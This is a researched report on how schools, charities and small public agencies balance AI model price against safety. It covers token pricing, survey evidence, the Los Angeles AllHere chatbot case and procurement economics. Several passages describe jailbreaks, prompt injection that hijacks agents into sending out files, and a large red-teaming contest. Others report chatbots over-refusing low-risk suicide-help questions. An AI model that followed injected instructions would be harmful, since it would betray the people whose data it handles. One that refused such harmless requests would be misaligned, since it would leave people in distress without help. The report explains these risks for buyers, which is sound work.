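# How schools, charities and small public agencies choose between cheaper and safer AI models

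## What do these institutions buy, and what do "cheaper" and "safer" mean?

Schools, charities and small public agencies mostly use AI in the form of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of writing and then produce text. A teacher asks one for a lesson plan, a caseworker has one summarise a file, and a council puts one on its website to answer questions about parking permits. Three parties are usually involved. The developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for example) trained the model. A vendor sells the product, which often runs on another company's model. The deployer is the school, charity or agency that uses the tool, and pupils, clients and residents will hold it responsible when something goes wrong.

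Schools, charities and small public agencies have little money and often nobody on staff who could test a model. *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that some US school officials feel overwhelmed by the number of tools on offer as they try to judge which are safe and worth paying for. Ambiguous terms make this harder. "Cheaper" can refer to the price of a small unit of text, a finished piece of work or a year's use, and "safer" covers at least five properties, any of which a model can have without the others.

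### Four routes to a model

| Route | Who picks the model | Who can change it | What price the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product built on another company's model | The vendor | The vendor | A licence fee; only the vendor sees what the model costs |
| Per-seat subscription | The vendor | The vendor, though some let an administrator choose from a short menu | A fixed fee per user |
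| Pay-per-use access to a hosted model | The deployer | The deployer; the developer can also update or retire the model | A price per unit of text, then a bill that depends on use |
| Open-weight model on own or rented hardware | The deployer | The deployer | Hardware, power and staff time; the model itself is often free |

Buying a finished product takes the least technical skill, but the buyer also learns the least about the model. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to teachers, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its staff keep testing which one suits which tool. An earlier version of its help page named particular models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, but for language models the current version names only the companies. Khan Academy's *Subprocessors Overview*, a list of the outside firms that handle its users' data, also names companies but no models, and one of those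 firms, OpenRouter, is a gateway to models from many developers. A single product may also use several models. OpenAI's description of the classroom tool SchoolAI lists GPT-4o for conversation and GPT-4.1 for harder steps such as multi-part maths problems. A head teacher who wants to check safety results for the model in a product may therefore have no model name to search for, or several.

Per-seat subscriptions are easier to budget for because the price doesn't depend on how much people use them. Microsoft sells its 365 Copilot assistant to education customers at $18 per user per month, or $10,800 a year for a staff of 50.

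With pay-per-use access, the deployer's own software sends text to a model on someone else's servers. The deployer chooses the model, but *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes the purchase as "a dated contract, not a model name alone", because the terms also include which model actually answers, how much reasoning it does by default and the price schedule of the day. Some of those terms concern safety. For example, Anthropic adds 10% to its token prices when a customer requires a recent model to run only in the United States, a condition that a public agency might want for its residents' data.

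An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Institutions can host such a model themselves or pay for access to a hosted version, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is available both ways. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, its weights are free under a permissive licence, while customers who don't want to host it can pay $1.40 per million units of input and $4.40 per million units of output, or buy a monthly coding plan for $12.60 to $112. An institution that hosts the model itself doesn't risk a vendor replacing it overnight, but it is responsible for the safeguards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people can get around an open-weight model's safeguards when it is self-hosted, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

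### Token price, task cost and total cost

Those prices are based on tokens. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge one rate for input tokens (everything the user or the software sends) and a higher one for output tokens (everything the model writes). For the models in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse data, list prices on 6 October 2026 ranged from six cents to $10 per million input tokens and from 40 cents to $50 per million output tokens.

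Two models with the same rates per token can still produce very different bills. One reason is that models split text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that sends each request to the cheapest suitable model, found that Qwen-3.5-9B turned the same prompt into about twice as many tokens as the GPT models did. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills it at the output rate even though the customer may never see it. Such reasoning made up 206 of the 272 output tokens in an average GPT-5-nano reply.

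Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, give an example that fits on two lines. They put one competition maths problem to two models, and both got it right:

- GPT-5.2: 1,023 output tokens × $14 per million = 1.4 cents
- Gemini 3 Flash: 12,335 output tokens × $3 per million = 3.7 cents

A model with a much lower token price can cost more for the finished task, in one case about two and a half times as much. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In the revised version, with twelve sets, the figure is 32%. The model with the lower list price is therefore still usually cheaper, and sometimes far cheaper. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model.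 But buyers can't tell from list prices how much they will save. A trial on a handful of questions won't settle it either, because the same model can use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another.

The total cost of a model includes staff time. If a council officer whose time costs $30 an hour spends one minute checking each reply, that check costs 50 cents, more than thirteen times as much as the more expensive of the two answers above. A model that saves two cents a reply but needs ten more seconds of checking therefore costs more overall. The total should also include training, user support and time spent on complaints, which don't appear on a price list.

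An institution that runs a model on its own hardware pays fixed costs instead of a charge per token. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight high-end graphics processors at $1.013 million, or about 38 cents a minute, including power, cooling and maintenance. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison work for Lenovo, which sells servers, but they acknowledge that hosted access may be the better buy when use is light or comes in bursts. School use is light and also comes in bursts. A server used six hours a day for 190 days a year is idle 87% of the time, so each token costs nearly eight times what it would if the server ran around the clock.

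Few small institutions would buy such a machine, and much of the appeal of cheap AI comes from two techniques that let models run on less hardware. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits than the usual 16. At four bits per weight, the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 would need roughly 0.4 terabytes of memory instead of 1.5. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and can do much of the teacher's work at a lower cost per task.

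### Five things called safety

A single safety score can hide a great deal. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models against ten written policies. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, which covered requests to invent personal details about real people or to pose as them. Newer models have replaced these, and Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool, so the figures are no guide to a purchase today. The distance between them is still a good reason to ask which kind of safety a vendor has in mind. Five kinds matter here:

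- Harmful replies to ordinary users. Someone asks in good faith and gets dangerous advice, or a reply that makes a bad situation worse.
- Resistance to deliberate misuse. A user wants something the model should not provide and tries to extract it, often with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's training to refuse.
- Resistance to prompt injection. The user is honest, but an email or web page that the model reads contains hidden instructions. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can act as well as write, those instructions can make it send out files or passwords, which is why the attack also goes by the name of agent hijacking.
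- Protection of personal data. This can fail with no attacker at all. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint evaluation of agents after earlier tests had shown that even routine handling of sensitive data can be hard for them, for instance when an agent misjudges how private something is or who will read it.
- Accuracy and fairness. The answer has to be right, and equally right for everyone who asks.

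No deployer can ignore any of these, but the order changes with the work.

A school that gives pupils an AI homework tutor worries first about how the model replies to ordinary users, such as a 14-year-old who types that nobody would notice if she were gone. Misuse is a close second, because some of her classmates will try to make the tutor say something obscene. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, has separate sections on filtering, security (which includes jailbreaks), data protection and mental health, and a product has to satisfy each of them.

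For a refugee charity, protecting personal data is by far the most important part of safety. The users are perhaps a dozen trained caseworkers, none of whom wants to jailbreak the model. But if one of them asks an agent with access to a client's whole case file to write to the client's landlord about a broken boiler, the letter could reveal that the client is waiting for an asylum decision and has a brother in hiding.

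The town council's assistant answers residents' questions about public services. It could give a tenant the wrong deadline for appealing a housing decision, or give the right deadline in English but the wrong one in Somali, and the tenant could lose the appeal as a result. Accuracy and fairness therefore matter most to the council. If the council later lets the same model open incoming email and update records, prompt injection becomes a more important risk, because anyone can send the council an email.

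### Refusals, attacks and a pupil in distress

Published safety results rely on a few measures. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that it fulfils, so a lower figure is safer. The two need not add up to 100%. Out of 100 harmful requests, a model might decline 90, fulfil six and answer the other four too vaguely to be useful.

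An attack success rate also depends on how hard the attackers tried. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once, and against some models far more often than others. A near-zero success rate on a short, fixed list of attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

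Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which the model declines harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, and the harm can go beyond wasted money. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, even though the question counted as low-risk.

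This is why a high refusal rate is little help in judging whether the homework tutor is safe for the pupil. She has not asked for anything harmful. A refusal does not help her, and it may contain none of the five supportive behaviours that *AI and Suicide Prevention* lists: naming the risk, showing concern, encouraging her to seek help, giving a specific place to find it, and inviting her to keep talking.

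*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them small, on social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, refused to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, while most of the others almost never refused. When the researchers told the models which signs of suicidal thinking a Reddit post contained, the models that had refused most refused less often, but four of the eight produced significantly more replies with at least one fault, such as wrong information or a failure to attend to the person's distress. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced refusals and also cut the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. Another AI model did the scoring, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but a buyer who looked only at refusals would have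 judged some of these models too favorably and others too harshly.

Stronger and newer chatbots have the same trouble. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, and used an AI judge to mark them against 22 criteria that clinicians helped to write. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time with no special instructions. Instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first reduced this to 24.9%. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still missed or mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, the same as before. Real teenagers may write differently from the simulated ones. Mock and colleagues point out that a refusal score cannot show whether a model notices a risk that emerges during a conversation.

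For schools in England, the Department for Education bases its standard on what happens to the pupil. It expects a product to detect distress, including indirect signs such as a burst of night-time use, direct the learner to human help every time, and alert the school's safeguarding lead. A model cannot send that alert on its own, so the vendor, or a school that buys its access by the token, has to build the alert and make sure it reaches a named member of staff.

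## How do schools, charities and small agencies choose AI today?

Most of these institutions use whatever model comes with a product instead of choosing the model themselves. For example, a school district buys a reading tool, a city employee subscribes to a chatbot, or an aid worker opens ChatGPT. Surveys and interviews give a fairly good picture of what institutions adopt and what they check first, but a much weaker one of how buyers weigh price against safety. None of the surveys, interviews or cases below records a buyer choosing between two models with prices and safety results for both.

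### What US school districts ask vendors

The broadest evidence on schools comes from *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), a US association of people who run technology in schools. Technology leaders in 607 districts across 44 states answered it between January and March 2026. Small districts are well represented, since 69% of those surveyed had fewer than 6,000 pupils. CoSN gives a margin of error of 4%, but that figure applies only to random samples, and these leaders chose to answer an email or follow a public link. Companies that sell technology to schools, including CDW Education and Lightspeed Systems, sponsored the survey and helped distribute it.

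CoSN asked what information districts require from vendors.

| Information the district requires | Share of districts |
|---|---|
| Safety | 55% |
| Interoperability (whether the product works with the district's other systems) | 46% |
| Usability | 45% |
| Evidence behind the design | 41% |
| Accessibility for all learners | 29% |
| None of these | 31% |

CoSN's summary of key findings gives the safety figure as 56%. The question covered all educational technology, so a respondent could have been thinking of a maths app or a bus-tracking system. CoSN also didn't define "safe", so a district that demands test results on how a chatbot replies to a pupil in distress and one that wants only a statement of where the vendor keeps pupils' data could both count towards the 55%.

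The second kind of request seems closer to normal practice. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) reports that vendors usually sign a data processing agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and go through legal, privacy and security reviews. The school district of Allentown, Pennsylvania, has a stricter procedure than many, with two phases and a list of non-negotiable conditions that includes student safety. But the specific conditions its superintendent, Carol Birks, described all concern data: the district owns every chat log, and the vendor may not sell pupils' data or train models on it. An AI homework tutor could meet those conditions and still give a 14-year-old dangerous advice.

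Coffey (2026), in *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity*, goes too far in taking CoSN's figure to mean that roughly 45% of districts do not address safety concerns, because a district can test a product itself without asking the vendor. But few small districts are likely to do so. Coffey also reports that schools often rely on vendors' own data and lack the means to review software for children's safety, which is consistent with CoSN's staffing figures. In districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils, 78% have between one and three technology staff, who also look after the network and the laptops. Across all districts, 65% reported too few staff for cybersecurity and 58% too few to support classroom technology.

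Despite this, many technology leaders don't think safety is especially hard to achieve. On a five-point difficulty scale, 35% chose one of the two easiest ratings and 44% chose the middle one. They may be right about the products they had in mind. They may also have been thinking of collecting documents, which is much easier than collecting evidence of how a model behaves.

Nearly three-quarters of the leaders said they could explain what a large language model is, but only 36% said the same of agentic AI, and a quarter had never heard the term. Buyers who don't know what an AI agent is probably won't ask vendors about agent hijacking.

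The share of school districts with guidelines on AI rose from 57% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Most of these guidelines deal with what happens after a purchase. To cover generative AI, 56% of districts had revised their acceptable use policy and 46% their rules on academic integrity, but only 19% had revised the policy that governs which teaching materials and technology they adopt.

### Free tools, trials and money

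A teacher can start using a free chatbot without asking anyone, but most districts have a rule meant to prevent this. CoSN found that 86% have some process for vetting free tools; 65% require a review by technology staff, and 61% keep a list of approved apps. These figures don't show how often teachers follow the process. One technology leader told CoSN of supervisors who bought a technology and "did not do any research".

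The number of products makes careful review difficult, even for districts that want to do it. Stateline, citing Instructure, which sells the Canvas learning platform, reported that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. Spending an hour on each would take one person about 75 working weeks, and a vendor can change the model behind a tool after the review.

Some districts try a product before they commit to it. Sumner County Schools in Tennessee wanted to raise flat reading scores in its middle schools, so it tried Coursemojo, an AI tool that gives pupils and teachers immediate feedback. The district tested the tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and then kept it. This is a sensible way to learn whether a tool helps with the problem the district wants to solve.

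Trials can also expose some safety faults. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Stateline about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and noticed that it misread English learners or marked them down unfairly. The account is second-hand, but a class could notice this sort of fault within days because it affects many pupils in the same way.

A small trial can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a chatbot badly mishandles one conversation in 1,000, and 25 pupils each have two conversations a day for five days. The trial would produce 250 conversations, with about a 22% chance that at least one is bad, and somebody would still have to notice it. In a district where 5,000 pupils used the chatbot at the same rate, the fault would occur about ten times a day.

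Neither CoSN nor Stateline reports how much a typical district spends on AI. Stateline cites only a national estimate, from the market research firm Grand View Research, that AI in US education brought in about $2.5 billion last year. Only 33% of technology leaders told CoSN they were very concerned about the financial impact of AI subscriptions, compared with 62% for pupils' data privacy and 75% for new forms of cyberattack. Budget constraints were still their top challenge, as they have been in 12 of the 13 years that CoSN has asked.

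Those answers are the closest the CoSN survey comes to comparing price with safety, but they don't establish how districts choose. A district can express concern about privacy in a survey without giving anything up. It may rank privacy well above price and still buy the cheaper of two products when both vendors have signed the same data agreement, because price is then the only difference it can see.

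### The Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, has far more staff than most districts in CoSN's sample. It also put its best-known AI purchase out to bid, but the project still collapsed within months of its launch.

In June 2023 the school board approved a contract worth up to $6.2 million with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build Ed, a chatbot depicted as a smiling sun. Ed would answer questions from pupils and parents. The price was low, at about $2.30 per pupil per year over five years for the 540,000 pupils the district spoke of serving, but the contract was very large for AllHere. LA School Report found that the company had much smaller contracts elsewhere, including one payment of $49,390 from a Texas district. Miami-Dade's schools paid it about $1.6 million, according to Government Technology, for a text-messaging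 service that preceded the AI chatbot.

The district considered three firms, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. A spokesperson called the bidding "rigorous and competitive" and said no existing product could do what the district wanted. The public can't check how the district compared the three firms. In September 2024, the education news site The 74 requested the bids and records of how officials had judged AllHere's qualifications, but the district had not released them by March 2026 (Keierleber and Moore, 2026, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*). Keierleber and Moore also obtained a calendar invitation to a meeting between AllHere's chief executive and senior district staff five months before the board's vote, though they could not confirm that the meeting took place.

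Ed appeared in March 2024. By mid-June AllHere had sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district removed the chatbot because the company no longer had people to supervise it. The district had paid about $3 million by then. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September, and in November federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. She pleaded not guilty.

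Meanwhile, a former senior engineer at AllHere, Chris Whiteley, had warned about the handling of pupils' data. LA School Report's *Whistleblower* explains that Ed drew on records such as grades and special education arrangements. Whiteley alleged that AllHere needlessly put pupils' personal details into prompts and shared them with other companies, and that seven out of eight requests went through overseas servers. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024) reports that such handling would have broken the contract. Whiteley said he warned district officials and got no reply. The district later said its terms forbade AllHere to store pupils' data abroad without permission. Such a term gives a district grounds for complaint after a breach, but someone still has to check where the data goes.

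The consequences continued in February 2026, when the FBI searched the home and office of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho. Carvalho, who has since resigned, denied any wrongdoing and had not been charged by June, according to Education Week (2026).

Experts who spoke to Education Week (2024) blamed a loosely defined problem, an inexperienced vendor and too little time to protect data. None of those faults lay in the language model. A model that scored better on resisting jailbreaks would have leaked the same records if AllHere had put them into the same prompts, and would have gone offline on the same day. The case is therefore poor evidence about cheap and expensive models. But it shows that a buyer can run a formal competition, write data protection into the contract and still miss the two risks that mattered most, the vendor's finances and its everyday handling of data.

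### Deciding not to buy

A district that can't tell whether a chatbot is safe for children can keep them from using it. Few districts did this in early 2026. In CoSN's survey, 1% of districts banned AI, 30% embraced it and 49% decided case by case. In September, the country's two largest districts announced limits. New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

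A district can refuse AI tools without needing any test results. But it gives up any good the tools would have done, and a pupil with a phone can still open a consumer chatbot after school, without the filters and alerts that a school product might have had. Even if these districts limit pupils' use, they still have to decide which tools teachers and office staff should use, so they may need to buy some.

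### How AI gets into city government without a review

Town councils and other small agencies have older and stricter purchasing rules than most charities. To find out how the rules work for AI, Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Most of the employees worked in technology departments.

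The sample suits a study of how purchasing works from the inside, but it doesn't represent local government as a whole. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and people those contacts introduced, and they ended up with mostly large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. Only three worked for cities with fewer than 200,000, the study's smallest category, and a city near that limit is still large compared with most towns.

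When a city buys something expensive, it usually publishes a request for proposals, has staff score the offers and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most AI in other ways. They base this on what the employees described rather than a count of purchases, so it can't be turned into a percentage.

The simplest way to buy AI is as a small purchase. Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount on a government payment card without inviting bids, and many AI subscriptions cost less than that. A procurement director explained that these limits use price to sort purchases by risk. This works reasonably well for office furniture but badly for AI, because a caseworker can paste the same confidential file into a cheap chatbot as into a system that cost the city half a million dollars.

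Free tools can bypass purchasing rules. An IT director recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper consent process for collecting data. The tool could have exposed residents' information, and its vendor could have used the recordings to improve its models. Donated tools can bypass the rules too. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, describe how the data company Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans. Because the city paid nothing, the software did not go through the usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council. Key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

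A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which is known as piggybacking. This saves months of work, but the second city often accepts the existing terms without adding any about AI. Vendors also add AI features to software that the city bought years ago, sometimes without telling anyone, and several employees had struggled to switch them off. One city was so uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker that it stopped paying for Zoom, but a city can't easily drop the software that runs its email.

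These routes connect price and safety in a way that has little to do with the models. Suppose a city reviews every software purchase above $10,000. A transcription service that costs $12,000 a year gets a security check and a negotiated contract. A $9,000 rival or a free one gets neither. A department in a hurry has a reason to prefer the cheaper services even if it doesn't need to save money, and nobody will find out whether they are less safe. The rule therefore makes a bad tool more likely to get through if it is cheap.

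Some cities have closed these gaps. One of the seven sent anything involving a company, including gifts, through a central review. Three had set up separate AI reviews, which can cover free and low-cost tools as well as formal bids. In others, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the IT department.

### What a city review looks for

Even when staff review an AI purchase, they may not test its safety. Johnson and colleagues found that IT staff commonly check a product's security, how easy it is to use and set up, and whether it fits the city's other systems. These checks suit ordinary software, which staff can usually assume will do what its programmers intended, but they don't cover whether a language model's answers are true. One employee said their team had bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes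 present as fact. The risk of inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

That omission is especially serious for a council assistant that tells tenants when they must appeal a housing decision. It is also easy to make, because vendors often did not volunteer basic facts about their systems, and employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask. Some cities now send vendors a standard fact sheet with questions about training data and test results, but a city that buys a $20 subscription on the vendor's usual terms has no obvious point at which to send one.

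Trying the product first would help, but the cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that a vendor kept behind a paywall. Sumner County, by contrast, tried its reading tool before signing a contract. After harms appeared in use, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract.

The interviews give more direct evidence about price than CoSN's survey does. Cost was central to these employees' decisions, and one of them described the job as being "stewards of residents' tax money". Four employees said their cities had turned down AI systems as too expensive. Two of the four worked for small cities, and the study included only three small-city employees. With such small numbers this may be chance, but it is consistent with price being decisive more often when budgets are small.

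Safety concerns also stopped purchases where someone had the authority to act on them. One city's policy required an AI review before a purchase could be approved. Its IT director turned down a product because the vendor refused to share basic information about its model's performance, calling it "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

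In the interviews, some purchases fell through because of price and others because of safety. No city in them rejected an expensive system and then bought a cheaper one with worse safety results, or paid more for better results. An employee who turns down a product because of its price may buy a competing one, wait a year or keep using paper forms, and each choice affects residents differently.

### In charities, the staff choose for themselves

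Purchasing rules matter less in charities, largely because so much AI use starts with individual workers. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on a survey of aid workers that collected 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries in January 2026. Nearly half of the responses came from sub-Saharan Africa. The Academy, which trains aid workers, ran the survey with Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that works with humanitarian data.

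Of these respondents, 95.3% had used AI for work and half used it every day. But 9.0% said their organisation had integrated AI widely, and nearly a third said it had not adopted AI at all. Only 3.0% called themselves expert users, and another 22% called themselves advanced. Among those who used AI to support their work, 67.8% relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

People volunteered for this survey and rated their own skills, and those who already like AI were probably more willing to take part. The true share of aid workers who use AI may therefore be well below 95%. The same bias makes the low figure for integration more believable, because keen users probably work for organisations that are keener on AI.

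Nearly 30% of the survey's respondents were already using AI agents, but only 23.3% reported that their organisation had a formal AI policy. These figures suggest that staff at the refugee charity with a dozen caseworkers may already be using AI before anyone in charge has thought about it. One caseworker might have a free account with one company, another might pay for a subscription to a different one, and a third might use whatever came with the office software. Each would have made a decision about price and privacy on the charity's behalf.

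The gap between AI use and AI policy was widest at the organisations with the least money. Staff of local organisations were the most frequent daily users of AI, but only 13% of them reported having a policy, compared with 31% at international charities and 39% at UN agencies. A policy doesn't guarantee a good choice, but a charity without one probably has no written rule against putting client files into free accounts.

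*Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, of 917 leaders and staff of non-profits, run by the consultancy Bridgespan and NTEN, a network for people who work with technology in non-profits. Only 4% of the 722 people who answered the question about integration considered AI meaningfully integrated into their organisation's work. Of the 340 who answered the question about plans, 8% had a formal plan for introducing it.

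When asked about major barriers, 34% of organisations named a lack of staff time to learn, 29% a lack of clear policies or strategy, and 27% cost. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much. Cost did not come first even though 69% of the organisations had no funding for AI of any kind. One reason may be that the tools their staff already use are free or cheap. The expensive part is the staff time needed to compare the tools, write rules for them and check what they produce, so a charity that lists "staff time" as its main barrier may really be short of money.

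### Charities that build a service

Some institutions can choose their AI model. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits are embracing AI but many struggle to find funding* describes a survey of nearly 200 non-profits. The survey separated "AI-powered" groups, whose main work depends on the technology, from "AI-assisted" ones, which use products like ChatGPT for back-office tasks. More than a third of respondents used AI in both ways. In schools, CoSN found that 22% of districts had projects to research and develop custom tools, up from 15% a year earlier. These tools include chatbots and apps that call a model directly, which let the district choose the model, and customised versions of ChatGPT, which offer less choice. By comparison, more than half of the districts were introducing AI through office software such as Gemini or Copilot.

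The charity cases that Wong and colleagues collected show the same difference. Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing charity with an annual budget of about $5 million, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to its roughly 60 staff. It bought the software through TechSoup, which supplies technology to non-profits. The charity reports saving more than 15 hours a week during its fundraising season, or about 15 minutes per employee. Both the product and the supplier were familiar, and the case mentions no comparison of models.

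Mobile Pathways is a much smaller organisation, with a budget of about $1 million, but its service is more ambitious. It helps immigrants to the United States and their advocates with the legal system. Approved legal aid workers enter an immigrant's government identification number into its Pathfinder platform, and AI agents assemble a legal history from public records and keep track of the case. The charity has experts review the platform, tests its cybersecurity, vets its users and sets different safeguards for general questions and questions about particular cases. More than 80% of users said Pathfinder improved their understanding of cases.

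The International Rescue Committee, which has a budget of about $1.3 billion, runs several AI services. Signpost answers displaced people's questions about aid and legal rights in several languages, over WhatsApp and other channels. aprendIA is an educational chatbot that OpenAI built for classrooms in crises. The organisation collects as little data as it can, strictly limits how that data is shared, and has an explicit policy that AI supports caseworkers without replacing their judgment.

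These precautions address risks that a general safety score would miss, such as a stranger looking up someone else's immigration case. But Wong and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate a framework for leaders, and they don't report which other models the charities considered, what each answer costs or how often the services get something wrong. The examples show how these charities protect a service once they have a model, but not how they chose the model or whether a cheaper one would have passed the same checks.

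The Austrian Red Cross's ACCORD unit gathers information about conditions in asylum seekers' countries of origin for use in asylum procedures. It uses a version of ChatGPT with extra training to draft short summaries in English and German for its database, according to *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research* by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala. Staff check every draft and have found invented details in some of them.

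Edwards and colleagues, three master's students at the London School of Economics, instead recommended running an open-weight model such as Llama or Mistral on the unit's own hardware, connected to a system that finds relevant documents for the model to answer from. Their main reason was privacy, because sensitive material would never leave the organisation. They preferred document search to retraining a model partly because it is cheaper to set up, and they suggested adding parts of the system as funds allow. They thought an outside company's model was acceptable for public or non-sensitive material.

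ACCORD is weighing price and safety together, but privacy is the only kind of safety deciding its choice. Running the model in-house would keep personal data out of another company's hands, but it would not make the summaries more accurate, and the unit would become responsible for the safeguards. ACCORD also hopes to use AI to sift large numbers of news articles, any of which could contain hidden instructions. Its database already holds checked summaries written by its staff, so before switching it could run both models on the same documents and count the invented details in each set of drafts.

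## When does a purchasing rule favour the cheaper model over the safer one?

A purchasing rule can favour the safer product only if the buyer can tell which product is safer. Prices are easy to compare, but the safety of an AI homework tutor depends largely on rare conversations that nobody at the school reads. Since 1970, economists have studied markets in which buyers can't easily judge quality, and their work helps explain why a buyer who wants a safe product may still choose a cheap one.

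### When buyers can't see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars think that price is too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners drop out.

Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop trade entirely. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality of the cars for sale is therefore *p*/2. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they value each one at only 0.75*p* and don't buy.

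The market for AI products hasn't collapsed like this, partly because buyers can see much of what a product does. But the same pressure applies to what they can't see. Suppose one vendor of a homework tutor pays clinicians to test its replies to pupils in distress, at $3 per pupil. A school district that can't tell this tutor from an untested one has no reason to pay the extra $3, so the vendor has less reason to keep testing.

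Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name lets customers punish a company for a bad product by no longer buying from it, but only if they find out that the product was bad.

Buyers may never find out about many AI failures. A teacher notices within a week that a chatbot is slow, but a refugee charity may never learn that a letter written by an AI agent revealed where a client's brother was hiding. Economists call something a credence good when buyers can't fully judge it even after using it. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define it slightly differently, as a good where the seller knows better than the customer what quality the customer needs. Car repairs are the usual example. A garage can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment) or charge for work it didn't do (overcharging).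 An AI vendor could likewise supply a model that is too weak for pupils in crisis, sell its most expensive one for questions about parking permits, or bill for a strong model while running a weak one.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices can keep sellers honest if, among other conditions, buyers can verify what they received or sellers are liable for supplying too little. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested this in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with 936 people, who traded as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. The table gives the results when buyers couldn't choose their seller or recognise sellers they had met before.

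| | Neither safeguard | Buyer can verify quality | Seller is liable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trades that took place | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyers who needed high quality but got low | 53% | 60% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Liability greatly reduced undertreatment, while verification had almost no effect. With neither safeguard in place, competition lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 units but did not reduce undertreatment. Even without liability or verification, 27% of sellers supplied the right quality in every round.

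The closest a school can come to verification is learning which model a product uses. The experiment suggests that this may help less than making the vendor liable for bad results. But liability worked so well partly because the experiment's rules prevented liable sellers from supplying too little. A liability clause in a real contract only lets the school seek compensation after it has discovered the harm.

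### Three ways to choose a winner

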